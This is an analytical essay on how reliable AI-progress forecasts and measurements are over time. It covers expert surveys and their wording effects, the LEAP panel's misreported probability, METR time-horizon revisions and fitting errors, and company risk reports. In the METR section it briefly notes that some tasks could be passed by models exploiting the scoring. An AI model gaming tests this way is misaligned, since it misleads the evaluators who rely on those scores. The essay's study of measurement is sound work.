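Grace and colleagues randomly varied how they asked when milestones would happen. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened (fixed probabilities). The other half gave the probability that it would happen within set periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years (fixed years). Someone with consistent beliefs would give answers that fit the same probability curve either way.

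Respondents as a group gave different forecasts depending on how the question was worded. In Adamczewski's tables for the 2023 survey, people asked how long it would take to reach a 50% chance of machines doing all tasks gave a median of 20 years. People asked for the probability at 20 years gave a median of 30%, and the median reached 50% only at 40 years. The gap is similar after curve-fitting and averaging, with 17 years from people given fixed probabilities and 34 from people given fixed years.

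That 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year change between waves. The gap between tasks and occupations is 69 years, which exceeds even the 48-year change in the occupations date. This gap is odd because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job.

The tasks and occupations questions differed by more than one word, so comparing their answers doesn't isolate the effect of that word. In the January 2024 preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) list several other differences. Only the tasks question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the occupations question, people had to forecast the automation of four specific jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and name a job that might be among the last to be automated. Thinking about surgeons may make full automation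 seem further away.

Some respondents may also have imagined companies replacing their workers, although the question told them to "think feasibility, not adoption". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* makes the same mistake when it explains the later date by stating that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability.

Wording can also affect the measured change between waves. Its effect would cancel out if it shifted answers by the same amount every time, but the gap between tasks and occupations wasn't constant. From 2016 to 2022, the tasks date moved one year earlier and the occupations date moved 28 years later. A survey with only one of these questions would have shown either stable opinion or a sharp turn towards scepticism, depending on the question.

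The evidence that forecasts really changed between 2022 and 2023 is much better. Both dates moved earlier, and both changes were statistically significant when Grace and colleagues compared only respondents who were given fixed probabilities. Even the wording that produced later dates gave a wait of 34 years in 2023, compared with 37 years for the two wordings combined in 2022. So it's reasonable to believe that researchers came to expect human-level AI sooner, but not that they expected it in 2047 specifically.

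Adamczewski recommends pooling the two questions and reporting a range, from a 20% chance by 2048 to an 80% chance by 2103. He worries that separate results let readers pick the one they like. As some evidence of this, he found seven articles that cited either date from the 2023 survey, of which six gave only the date for tasks and the seventh gave both. Pooling would prevent such selective citation, but it would also hide the best evidence that the answers are fragile. A short summary could instead give both dates in one sentence.

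Wording doesn't always matter this much. In 2023, the median answers to four differently worded questions about AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad were all 5% or 10%. But all four questions asked for percentages. Grace and colleagues describe another experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, and those who first saw the odds of other rare events gave much lower answers.

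### Asking the 2016 respondents again

In late 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed a new sample of researchers and recontacted all 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022).

The new sample put a 50% chance of human-level AI at 2060, against 2058 for the 2016 sample. Grace's work gives 2061 for the 2016 sample, but Zhang and colleagues combined individual answers differently and reanalysed the old data with their own method before comparing. If they had compared 2060 with Grace's 2061, the date would have appeared to move one year earlier instead of two years later.

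They also changed the definition for the new sample, so that machines had to outperform the median paid human at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. This is easier than beating human workers at every task. An easier milestone should come sooner, so the nearly unchanged date may hide a shift towards later expectations. AI Impacts, which organised the original series, notes in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) that the 2019 team had reworded or altered many questions.

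The returning respondents got the original definition. Their date moved 14 years later, from 2062 to 2076. This shift was about as large as the change between 2022 and 2023, but in the opposite direction. The 14-year shift wasn't statistically significant because Zhang and colleagues could match only 49 people's answers.

Those who replied also differed from the 2016 sample as a whole. Only 14% had taken their first degree in Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't reply, and researchers educated in Asia tend to expect human-level AI sooner. This may be why the 49 gave a slightly later date than the full sample in 2016. This difference can't by itself explain the 14-year move, since the same 49 people answered both times.

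### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

A much larger panel, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), began in mid-2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 339 experts for it (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025), and superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The surveys are roughly monthly, each on its own theme, and participants give written reasons along with their numerical answers. Not everyone answers every survey. The second had 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025).

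The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and the public twice, nine months apart, how important AI will be by 2040. They answered on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25.

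The averages rose only slightly, but about a quarter of participants moved more than one level from their first answer, 15% up and 11% down. The other 74% stayed within one level. If the institute had surveyed new samples instead of the same people, it would have seen the small rise but missed these larger individual changes.

Some of that movement may be noise. When people are asked a vague question twice within two weeks, a few will give quite different answers without having learned anything. If the institute repeated the question to a random subset after two weeks, it could subtract this variation from the nine-month change. The institute did keep the target year at 2040, which makes the answers easier to compare. The fixed-years questions in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI ask about a number of years from the survey date, so the calendar year changes with each wave.

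### Early signs of underestimation

LEAP also asks questions that resolve soon, and two early results suggest that the experts underestimated AI progress. One is about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed.

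A reader commented below the post that this looked more dramatic than it was. The section had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 had solved five. Before that, the four best models had solved one each, and three different problems between them. This is a good reason not to treat the miss as a precise measure of how badly experts understand AI. But the forecast was still wrong, because it was about the best single score. The experts had in effect predicted that the best model would solve two problems, and it solved five.

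The other result concerns METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate. In April and May 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5. Before the survey had even closed, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. (Anyone who answered in the last few days could have looked this up.)

Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between late April and the end of December means a doubling about every seven months, the old long-run trend that Bengio and colleagues also used. At the faster pace that AISI had calculated from METR's data, a doubling every 4.2 months, the horizon would have reached about six hours.

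The median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030. Getting there from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 would take about 1.2 doublings in three to four years, or one doubling every two and a half to three and a quarter years. The medians therefore imply that progress would slow abruptly in January 2027. Some experts may have had reasons to expect a slowdown, but it seems more likely that many answered the questions separately and never compared their answers. Organisers can check for contradictions like this as soon as a survey closes, years before the forecast resolves.

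An accuracy report would be better evidence than two examples that both depend on the same recent progress in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute has published results for later surveys, including the ninth in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), but it doesn't yet seem to have published an overall accuracy score for the panel.

### A share of votes reported as a probability

The most instructive error in LEAP was in the reporting. For the first survey, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In their November 2025 report, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario.

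The experts hadn't given that probability. They had estimated what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match. Yarrow Bouchard raised this objection on the Effective Altruism Forum. A forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean she has a 55% chance of winning. In *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020), Matt Grossman suggests that people also make the reverse mistake, taking a 75% chance of winning to mean a landslide.

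One of the report's authors quickly agreed to a smaller correction, adding that the scenario only had to be the best match of the three, but defended calling the answers probabilities. Bouchard then asked other readers for help. A pseudonymous forum writer took up the argument and later set it out in full. As titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows, the report had mixed up three questions:

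| Question | Where it appeared | Answer from someone who gives rapid progress a 23% chance |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | Main text | 23% |
| How likely is "rapid" to be the panel's most common choice? | Footnote | 36% |
| What share of the panel will choose "rapid"? | The survey itself | 35% |

The 36% assumes that the panel will choose "rapid" with a 90% probability if progress is rapid and a 20% probability if it isn't. The calculation is 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 0.36. For the last row, titotal imagines a panel of 57 people, of whom 49 will choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 11 if it isn't. The average, weighted by the same 23%, is about 20 people, or 35%. (The post has 13 instead of 11 at one point, but the results only work with 11.)

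The best answer is 35% only because the institute scores forecasts by squared error. Under absolute error, it would be 11 people, or about 20%. Few respondents are likely to have worked this out while answering a question three and a half pages long, most of which described the scenarios.

By early December, the institute had corrected all three references in the report and the wording of its launch post. The report now gives 23% as the share of panellists that the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. The question is now described accurately, but the correction doesn't change the answers of people who misread it. At least one superforecaster on the panel, David Mathers, admitted misreading it, and nobody knows how many others did. The 23% therefore probably mixes estimates of the scenario's probability with estimates of its share of votes.

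The institute asked such a roundabout question partly so that the forecasts could be scored. In 2030 people may still disagree about whether progress was rapid, but anyone can count the panel's votes. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, also argued that even a stubborn person who will always see rapid progress can usefully predict what more reasonable colleagues will say. He thought critics were making too much of one question, since several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's five main findings.

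These are decent arguments for including the question, and titotal accepted that the error didn't undermine the rest of the report. But a 50% answer could come from someone who thinks rapid progress is as likely as not, or from someone who thinks the panel will vote at random, and one question can't separate these beliefs. To fix this, titotal proposed asking directly for the probability of each scenario, then for the panel's most likely choice, and then for the share of the panel that would agree if progress really were rapid. The institute could also ask a random half of the panel the direct question and the other half the indirect one, which would show how much the wording had mattered.

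Bouchard also objected that the slow scenario was too ambitious because it included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher. The author who replied pointed out that "best matching" allowed people to choose it even if they expected less progress, and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already arrived. The correction didn't settle this dispute about how to design the question.

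### Summaries that leave out the conditions

An error can remain in material based on a report after the report is corrected. After the institute corrected its launch post, an automatically generated summary below the post still gave the 23% as a chance of rapid progress.

The institute's own summary of the eighth survey repeats a milder version of the error. Its heading gives a median forecast that artificial general intelligence will "occur by 2050". According to the text underneath, the question was when most LEAP panellists would agree that it exists, and 2050 was the median year if they agree before 2100. The median expert put the chance of agreement before 2100 at 80%. Once the other 20% is included, the overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.5/0.8). That is around 2057, halfway between the experts' 50% year of 2050 and their 75% year of 2065. The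 post also defines artificial general intelligence inconsistently, by comparison with top human performance in a footnote and with the 90th percentile of professionals in the text.

In between, Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected that the summary of the fifth survey omits caveats that appear in the full report. The institute had written that superforecasters were the "most bullish" group about AI forecasting, because their median date for AI beating a superforecaster benchmark was 2028, against 2030 for experts. Many respondents expected AI to win early partly because of how the benchmark works. It compares new AI systems with a fixed human result from 2024, has many questions on data-rich subjects such as weather and sport, and gives AI developers repeated attempts.

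Good Judgment's complaint is weaker than titotal's. It sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in playing down the prospect of AI replacing them. The summary also mentioned that the significance of the milestone "is debated", and 2028 is earlier than 2030. Still, someone who read only the summary would probably conclude that superforecasters expected AI to become better than them at forecasting in general, which many of them had explicitly denied.

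### How readers found the errors

Bouchard could find the LEAP error because Murphy and colleagues had printed the whole question in the report. The individual answers wouldn't have revealed it, since percentages look the same whether they are probabilities or shares of votes. Good Judgment also needed the full report to compare with the summary.

Other errors are visible only in the data. The *2022 AI expert survey results* post let readers download the answers for their own analysis, and AI Impacts published the anonymised data for 2023 as well. Adamczewski used the 2023 data to check how well the curves fitted each person's answers. The fit was extremely bad for more than 15% of respondents. In one case, the curve turned a 90% chance into 99.98%. Better curves barely changed the headline dates.

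He had to write new code to do this, because the original analysis required running pieces of code by hand in an undocumented order. AI Impacts published his critique on its website and plans to use his code for future surveys.

The same team has been less consistent about recording its smaller changes. A footnote in the 2024 preprint explains that the 2022 survey's date for all tasks was originally 2059 and changed to 2060 after revisions to the code and data cleaning. The 2025 journal version gives 2060 without that note. The preprint also states that all but four of 39 tasks would probably be feasible within ten years, but then lists six exceptions. The journal version corrects the number to six, but only readers who compare the two versions will notice the change.

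Correcting the LEAP report took more than publishing it. Bouchard's argument did not persuade the authors at first. Settling the matter took a second critic with a reputation for mathematics, and authors willing to keep replying in public. The two critics examined only one of the report's 18 questions in this detail. Two other questions also asked about percentages of the panel, but titotal had no time to study them as closely and said only that they seemed less confusing at a glance.

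## Repeated capability measurements when the tests change

Organisations that test AI systems can't reuse a test for decades the way survey organisers can reuse a question, because the best models eventually solve nearly every task. The test is then saturated, and a model that is slightly better than its predecessor gets almost the same score as one that is vastly better. The testers can add harder tasks, but then a new score may differ from an old one because the tasks changed, even if the models didn't.

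METR's time horizon is a useful case because METR changed its tasks in 2026 and published old and new results for some of the same models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure because benchmark scores are hard to relate to real work, whereas human working time is a familiar unit. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that people widely share the resulting chart, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. A change in the chart's slope therefore matters to many people who won't read the methods.

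### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR gives the same tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, to skilled people and to AI models. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took when they succeeded. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the tasks had no usable human times, so METR used an expert's estimate for those. Each model tries each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail.

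METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results. If a task takes a person time t, the model's chance of success is:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The curve has two parameters, h and β. When the task length t equals h, the chance of success is half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a horizon of two hours and a β of 1 should succeed at 67% of one-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks. With a β of 2, the figures are 80% and 20%.

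The 80% horizon is calculated from the same two numbers, as h × (1/4)^(1/β). In this example it is 30 minutes when β is 1 and one hour when β is 2. So the 50% and 80% horizons aren't separate measurements. If a model improves only on very long tasks, its fitted curve flattens and its 80% horizon can fall.

A model with a two-hour horizon may always solve some two-hour tasks and never solve others, rather than having an even chance at each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its horizon therefore depended heavily on which tasks of that length were in the suite.

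### The January 2026 revision

In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks, up from 170 in the previous version. METR added 73 tasks, dropped 15, and revised the definitions or human times of 53. Only 102 tasks, less than half of the new suite, carried over unchanged. METR fixed faults including confusing instructions, scoring errors, and tasks that models could pass by exploiting the scoring.

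The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which gave much tighter estimates for the best models. The upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks.

METR also replaced the software that runs the tests, moving from its own program, Vivaria, to AISI's Inspect. A model's horizon could now change because of the tasks, the software or luck. To separate these, METR ran three models on every combination of old and new, with these results in minutes:

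| Model | Old tasks, old software | Old tasks, new software | New tasks, old software | New tasks, new software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon hardly changed. For o3, the new software lowered the horizon by 17% on the old tasks but raised it by 3% on the new ones. The new tasks raised it by 23% under the old software and by 53% under the new. Some of this variation is due to chance. METR concluded that the software explained a fairly small share of the changes, which is consistent with the results on the new tasks.

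METR also compared five models' success rates task by task on the old suite, which is a more sensitive check than comparing horizons. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software, and the other three models showed no clear difference. One of those three was Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose horizon had risen from 122 to 164 minutes on identical tasks, so a horizon can evidently move by a third without any detectable change in what the model can do.

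The larger shifts came with the new tasks. METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models in the old series. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and Opus 4.5's rose by 11%. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, and the March 2023 version fell by 35%, from 5.4 to 3.5. The later GPT-4 had looked much more capable than the earlier one on the old tasks, but the two were practically equal on the new ones.

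No single conversion factor could join the two series, because horizon estimates rose for the recent models and fell for the older ones. GPT-5's horizon was about 26 times that of the March 2023 GPT-4 on the old suite and about 61 times on the new one. OpenAI released the two models about 29 months apart, so the implied doubling time is 6.2 months on the old suite and 4.9 months on the new one.

METR's fitted trends moved in the same direction, except over the longest period:

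| Models released | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Growth per year, old suite | Growth per year, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 4.6 times | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 10 times | 17 times |

Under METR's new suite, the doubling time since 2023 is 21% shorter, so doublings come 26% more often. METR described this progress as 20% more rapid, which understates the change. The difference also compounds, so three years of growth multiply the time horizon by about 330 at the new rate, compared with about 99 at the old one.

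The estimated growth rate depends even more on the starting date than on the tasks. The LessWrong post *metr time horizons now 10x year* concluded from the revision that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. Starting from 2023 would have given sevenfold, and using METR's new figure for models since 2024 would have given seventeenfold.

The unchanged figure for 2019 onwards offers limited reassurance because it mixes old and new estimates. METR had no new results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so it combined their old estimates with the new ones for later models. Nobody knows whether the new tasks would have lowered those three models' horizons as they lowered GPT-4's. If so, the long-run trend would be steeper too.

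METR pointed out that 131 days lies within the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days, but explained that this is weak reassurance because the interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, and much of the new suite was the same as the old. METR acknowledged that the added tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. It judged the better suite worth a slight change in the quantity it was estimating.

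Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis suggests why GPT-4's estimates were so unstable. They used METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how hard each task is for AI, and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard. A model with roughly even odds of completing tasks at one of these lengths has roughly even odds at all of them, so changing a few tasks can change its estimated horizon a lot. Going from 3 to 30 minutes therefore also takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

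### A corrected mistake and a search for others

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected an error in its curve fitting, which Alexander Barry explained in a post for METR later that month. The code had penalised steep curves (a technique called regularisation), which made every curve slightly too flat. A strong model passes most of the tasks in the suite, so most of its data lie on the upper part of its curve, and flattening the curve pushes the point where it crosses 50% further out. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

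METR published the correction in the dated update log on its results page. It noted that a regularisation mistake had affected the measurements but did not give the size or direction of the error. Someone who had copied a number in February would learn from the log that it was wrong, but would have to find Barry's post to learn by how much.

Barry then checked what other reasonable choices would have done to the results.

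| What he varied | Effect on recent models |
|---|---|
| The selection of tasks | 50% horizon often changes by a factor of two in either direction |
| The shape of the curve | 50% horizon falls by up to 35%; 80% horizon rises by up to 100% |
| Private tasks only | 50% horizon usually changes by 5–10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's falls by 40% |
| Allowance for errors in task lengths | 50% horizon falls by perhaps 30%, with anything from 0 to 60% possible |
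| A cap of eight hours on task length | 50% horizon falls by 10–15% |

METR's published intervals include only the uncertainty from the selection of tasks. Barry found that the other choices generally leave the results inside those intervals, but most of them lower recent 50% horizons, so the intervals may be wide enough but centered too high.

A few careless failures on very short tasks also distort the whole logistic fit, because the curve predicts that a strong model will almost never fail such tasks. When Barry altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better.

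The 40% drop on private tasks has a more ordinary cause. About 15% of the tasks are public, and Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5 on a handful of them, mostly problems about making AI code run better. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any public tasks. Since Opus 4.6 does well on this sort of problem generally, Barry suspected that the drop reflected how much a few tasks can affect the result.

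*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside analysis, focused on the human completion times. METR ignores people's failed attempts, and counting them would raise horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor doesn't affect their growth rate.

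ErnestScribbler couldn't test one exception without more data from METR. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest, and the growth rate is also wrong.

### The November 2026 update

Even the enlarged suite was soon too easy. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart might soon be obsolete. On 8 May, METR added a notice to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

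On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results on a harder set of tasks. The horizon was now doubling about every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase each year. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

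January's rate for models since 2023 was a doubling every 4.3 months. The change from 4.3 to 3.6 months can be read as faster progress only if some models have run on both sets of tasks, neither set is trivial or impossible for those models, and the human times are comparable across the two sets. According to Faisal, most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, which seriously weakens the comparison.

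Errors in the experts' estimates of task length can change the measured doubling time. At the new rate, there would be about 5.6 doublings in the 20 months from March 2025, when METR published its first chart, to November 2026. If the experts guessed twice the true length for the longest tasks, one of those doublings didn't happen, and the true doubling time is roughly 4.4 months. Barry had found that even a typical estimate could be off by a factor of up to four, though such errors partly cancel out unless the estimates share a bias.

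In news coverage, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) and Faisal both misreported the original chart's doubling time as about four months, when it was seven. Four months is close to the doubling time METR calculated for recent models in January 2026. Readers of these reports would conclude that the trend had barely changed, although the headline rate had nearly doubled since 2025.

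METR also tried tasks that no program can mark. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs good enough to use. However, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on this task, whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These results probably reflect how developers train models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that work without checkable answers is much harder to study and especially to quantify. Because METR has only a few such tasks, it can't yet give a doubling time for judgement. People can therefore plot only the part of the update that covers the work AI does best.

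### Does the measure mean what people take it to mean?

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart badly misleads people about real work. He compared it with figures that OpenAI and Google published about tasks inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the internal horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates for the same models extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

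Part of that gap comes from the extrapolation. Naam's comparison converts scores from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a different measure, into METR horizons. For the best models on 1 September, the conversion gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. In May, METR had put the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes, and even a doubling every 3.6 months would have raised that only to about seven hours by September. The converted horizon was therefore probably much longer than any METR had measured. But even if the conversion was ten times too high, the chart would still give horizons three or four times as long as the companies found.

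METR's Thomas Kwa, one of the measure's main authors, had conceded much of the general point in a January post for the organization. He wrote that the tasks, unlike most jobs, are self-contained and well specified, and that horizons vary greatly between kinds of work. They were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. He also warned that a 50% horizon doesn't mean people can hand all shorter tasks to AI, since some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more.

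*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. It similarly treats the resulting horizons as summaries of one benchmark, which depend on the choice of human baseline and the type of task.

Kwa defended the slope of the trend but not the exact horizons. He said he had no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, but he stood by a long-run doubling every six to seven months. The slope holds up well against errors in the human times, as the small changes in ErnestScribbler's doubling times later confirmed, but less well against a change of tasks. After Kwa wrote, Time Horizon 1.1 made the slope since 2023 about a quarter steeper. A long-run average is also of little use for planning next year if the recent pace is nearly twice as fast.

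A deeper objection is that nobody has a unit of AI capability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, compares capability with temperature. One more degree Celsius is the same amount of extra heat anywhere on the thermometer, but one more benchmark point, or one more doubling of a time horizon, needn't be the same amount of extra capability. Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes is an example.

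They also warn that the pattern may differ again for tasks longer than about 30 hours, the longest they studied. If tasks of 30 to 100 hours are about equally hard for AI, horizons will rise sharply once models can do any of them, and progress will seem to accelerate suddenly. If difficulty rises steeply over that range, progress will seem to stall. Neither would necessarily mean that the models' rate of improvement had changed.

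### Linking tests without human times

Epoch AI's alternative, the Epoch Capabilities Index, avoids human times altogether. It uses item response theory, a statistical method that exam boards also use to compare pupils who sat different papers. The method estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each test together, from all the available scores. In its simplest form:

log-odds of success = ability − difficulty

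Suppose model A scores 50% on an old test, which gives log-odds of 0. If we set the old test's difficulty at 0, A's ability is also 0. Model B scores 88% on the old test (log-odds of 2) and 27% on a new one (log-odds of −1), so B's ability is 2 and the new test's difficulty is 3. Model C takes only the new test and scores 73% (log-odds of 1), so its ability is 4. B's two scores put A and C on the same scale, even though A and C never took the same test.

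The connection is only as accurate as those two scores. If B had scored 95% on the old test instead of 88%, its ability would be 2.9, and C's would rise from 4 to 4.9 even though C's own score hadn't changed. The same seven-point difference near the middle of the scale, from 50% to 57%, would have raised C's ability by only 0.3. Models that have nearly saturated the old test therefore connect it poorly to the new one, so testers need to replace a test before models saturate it.

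With this method, an old benchmark remains useful after it saturates because it still separates the older models. Nguyen and Fithian point out that Epoch AI can combine many benchmarks because it doesn't need a human completion time for every task, but that this makes the index harder to interpret. A minister can picture a job that takes a person a day, but not a ten-point rise in the index. Converting the points back into hours runs into Naam's difficulty.

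The two approaches have much in common despite their different units. Nguyen and Fithian calculated each model's ability from METR's tasks and rescaled the results to fit METR's chart. The rescaled results matched METR's time horizons almost exactly. METR's chart may therefore work mainly as an ability index labeled in hours. If so, it can still rank models well where the hours are doubtful.

Stanford's AI Index mostly replaces its benchmarks with harder ones as they saturate. To compare different tests, its editors plot AI scores as a percentage of a human score. The chart shows clearly when AI overtakes people on each test, but the human baselines differ. Ordinary volunteers can label photographs, while graduate-level science questions need specialists, so 100% on one test isn't the same achievement as 100% on another. Passing the human score on an old test also doesn't show how a model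 would have done on the test that replaced it.

### What a bridging comparison can establish

A bridging comparison shows how much the results for particular models change when testers alter only the method. METR's work on o3 made this comparison separately for tasks and software. Such a comparison can't show which method is right. The new tasks gave o3 a longer horizon and GPT-4 a shorter one, and METR preferred the new figures because it judged the new tasks to be better made.

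The result also does not automatically apply to other models, because METR left out 19 of its 33. Some were no longer available. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools, and METR might then not have been testing the same system. Others were far from the frontier when they came out. The comparison is therefore weakest for the early years, which strongly influence the long-run trend.

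METR managed to run o1-preview and a version of GPT-4 on the new tasks before OpenAI retired the two models. Testers could make this routine by running new tasks on every model with an announced retirement date, well before they need the tasks. They could also keep a few open-weight models as permanent reference points, since nobody can withdraw a model that others have already downloaded.

None of this helps much when the new tasks differ in kind. Every model from a year ago was clearly below the bar at designing evaluations, so their results can't show how much better one was than another. The judges' standards may also rise as they see better work. METR could check for this by mixing last year's designs with the new ones and having staff grade them all without knowing which model wrote which.

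The meaning of a test score can also change while the tasks stay the same. If developers train their models more and more on work that a computer can mark, scores on such work will rise faster than general usefulness. Running old and new tests side by side won't reveal this if a computer marks both. Comparing the scores with results from real work might reveal it, so the companies' internal figures are valuable despite the problems with Naam's conversion.

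METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that comes closer to real work. METR asked people to speed up a program for training a model, and randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The result comes from one task with an easily measured answer, so it is weak evidence about judgement. But it compares the two models directly in hours, which need no conversion, and METR can repeat the comparison with later models for as long as Anthropic keeps Opus 4.6 available.

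## Company risk reports and whether later readers can check them

AI companies have the best evidence on how much their models help with real work, because only they can see the tasks, the failures and the models they haven't released. Some now publish part of this evidence in regular reports, and European and Californian rules require more. Whether anyone can learn from the errors in these reports depends on who can read them and whether each new edition must revisit the previous one.

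### What developers have to publish

Anthropic sets its own schedule of a risk report every three to six months and published the first two in February and August 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has sections on the reports' timing, contents, redactions and external review, but none devoted to earlier conclusions. The rules also change between reports. Anthropic revised them four times in under five months, from *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, to version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July. In one revision, Anthropic allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that appoints some of its directors, to request external reviews and approve the reviewers.

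The company does report on its progress toward the goals in its public Frontier Safety Roadmap. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that these goals aren't binding but that Anthropic promises to report whether it meets them. In April it announced that it had met two, by launching some ambitious research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. Goals like these are easy to grade because they only require the company to start or write something, but meeting them doesn't show whether anything became safer.

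Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that developers can show they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. Signatories send the European Commission's AI Office a safety framework, which is a policy for identifying and handling severe risks, and a model report on each model the Code covers. A developer must update a model report if it has reason to think its case for calling the risks acceptable no longer holds. For its most capable models, it must update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions, and explain what changed and why. It must also review its framework at least once a year and list any occasions when it failed to follow the framework.

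Under the Code, signatories divide each risk into tiers and forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution and must state their assumptions, which gives a grader most of what they need. But the developer also defines the tiers and is the first to judge whether a model has crossed one, and the Code doesn't call for it to score its previous forecast. The public may never see the forecast either, since signatories publish only summaries, and only where these help to deal with the risks.

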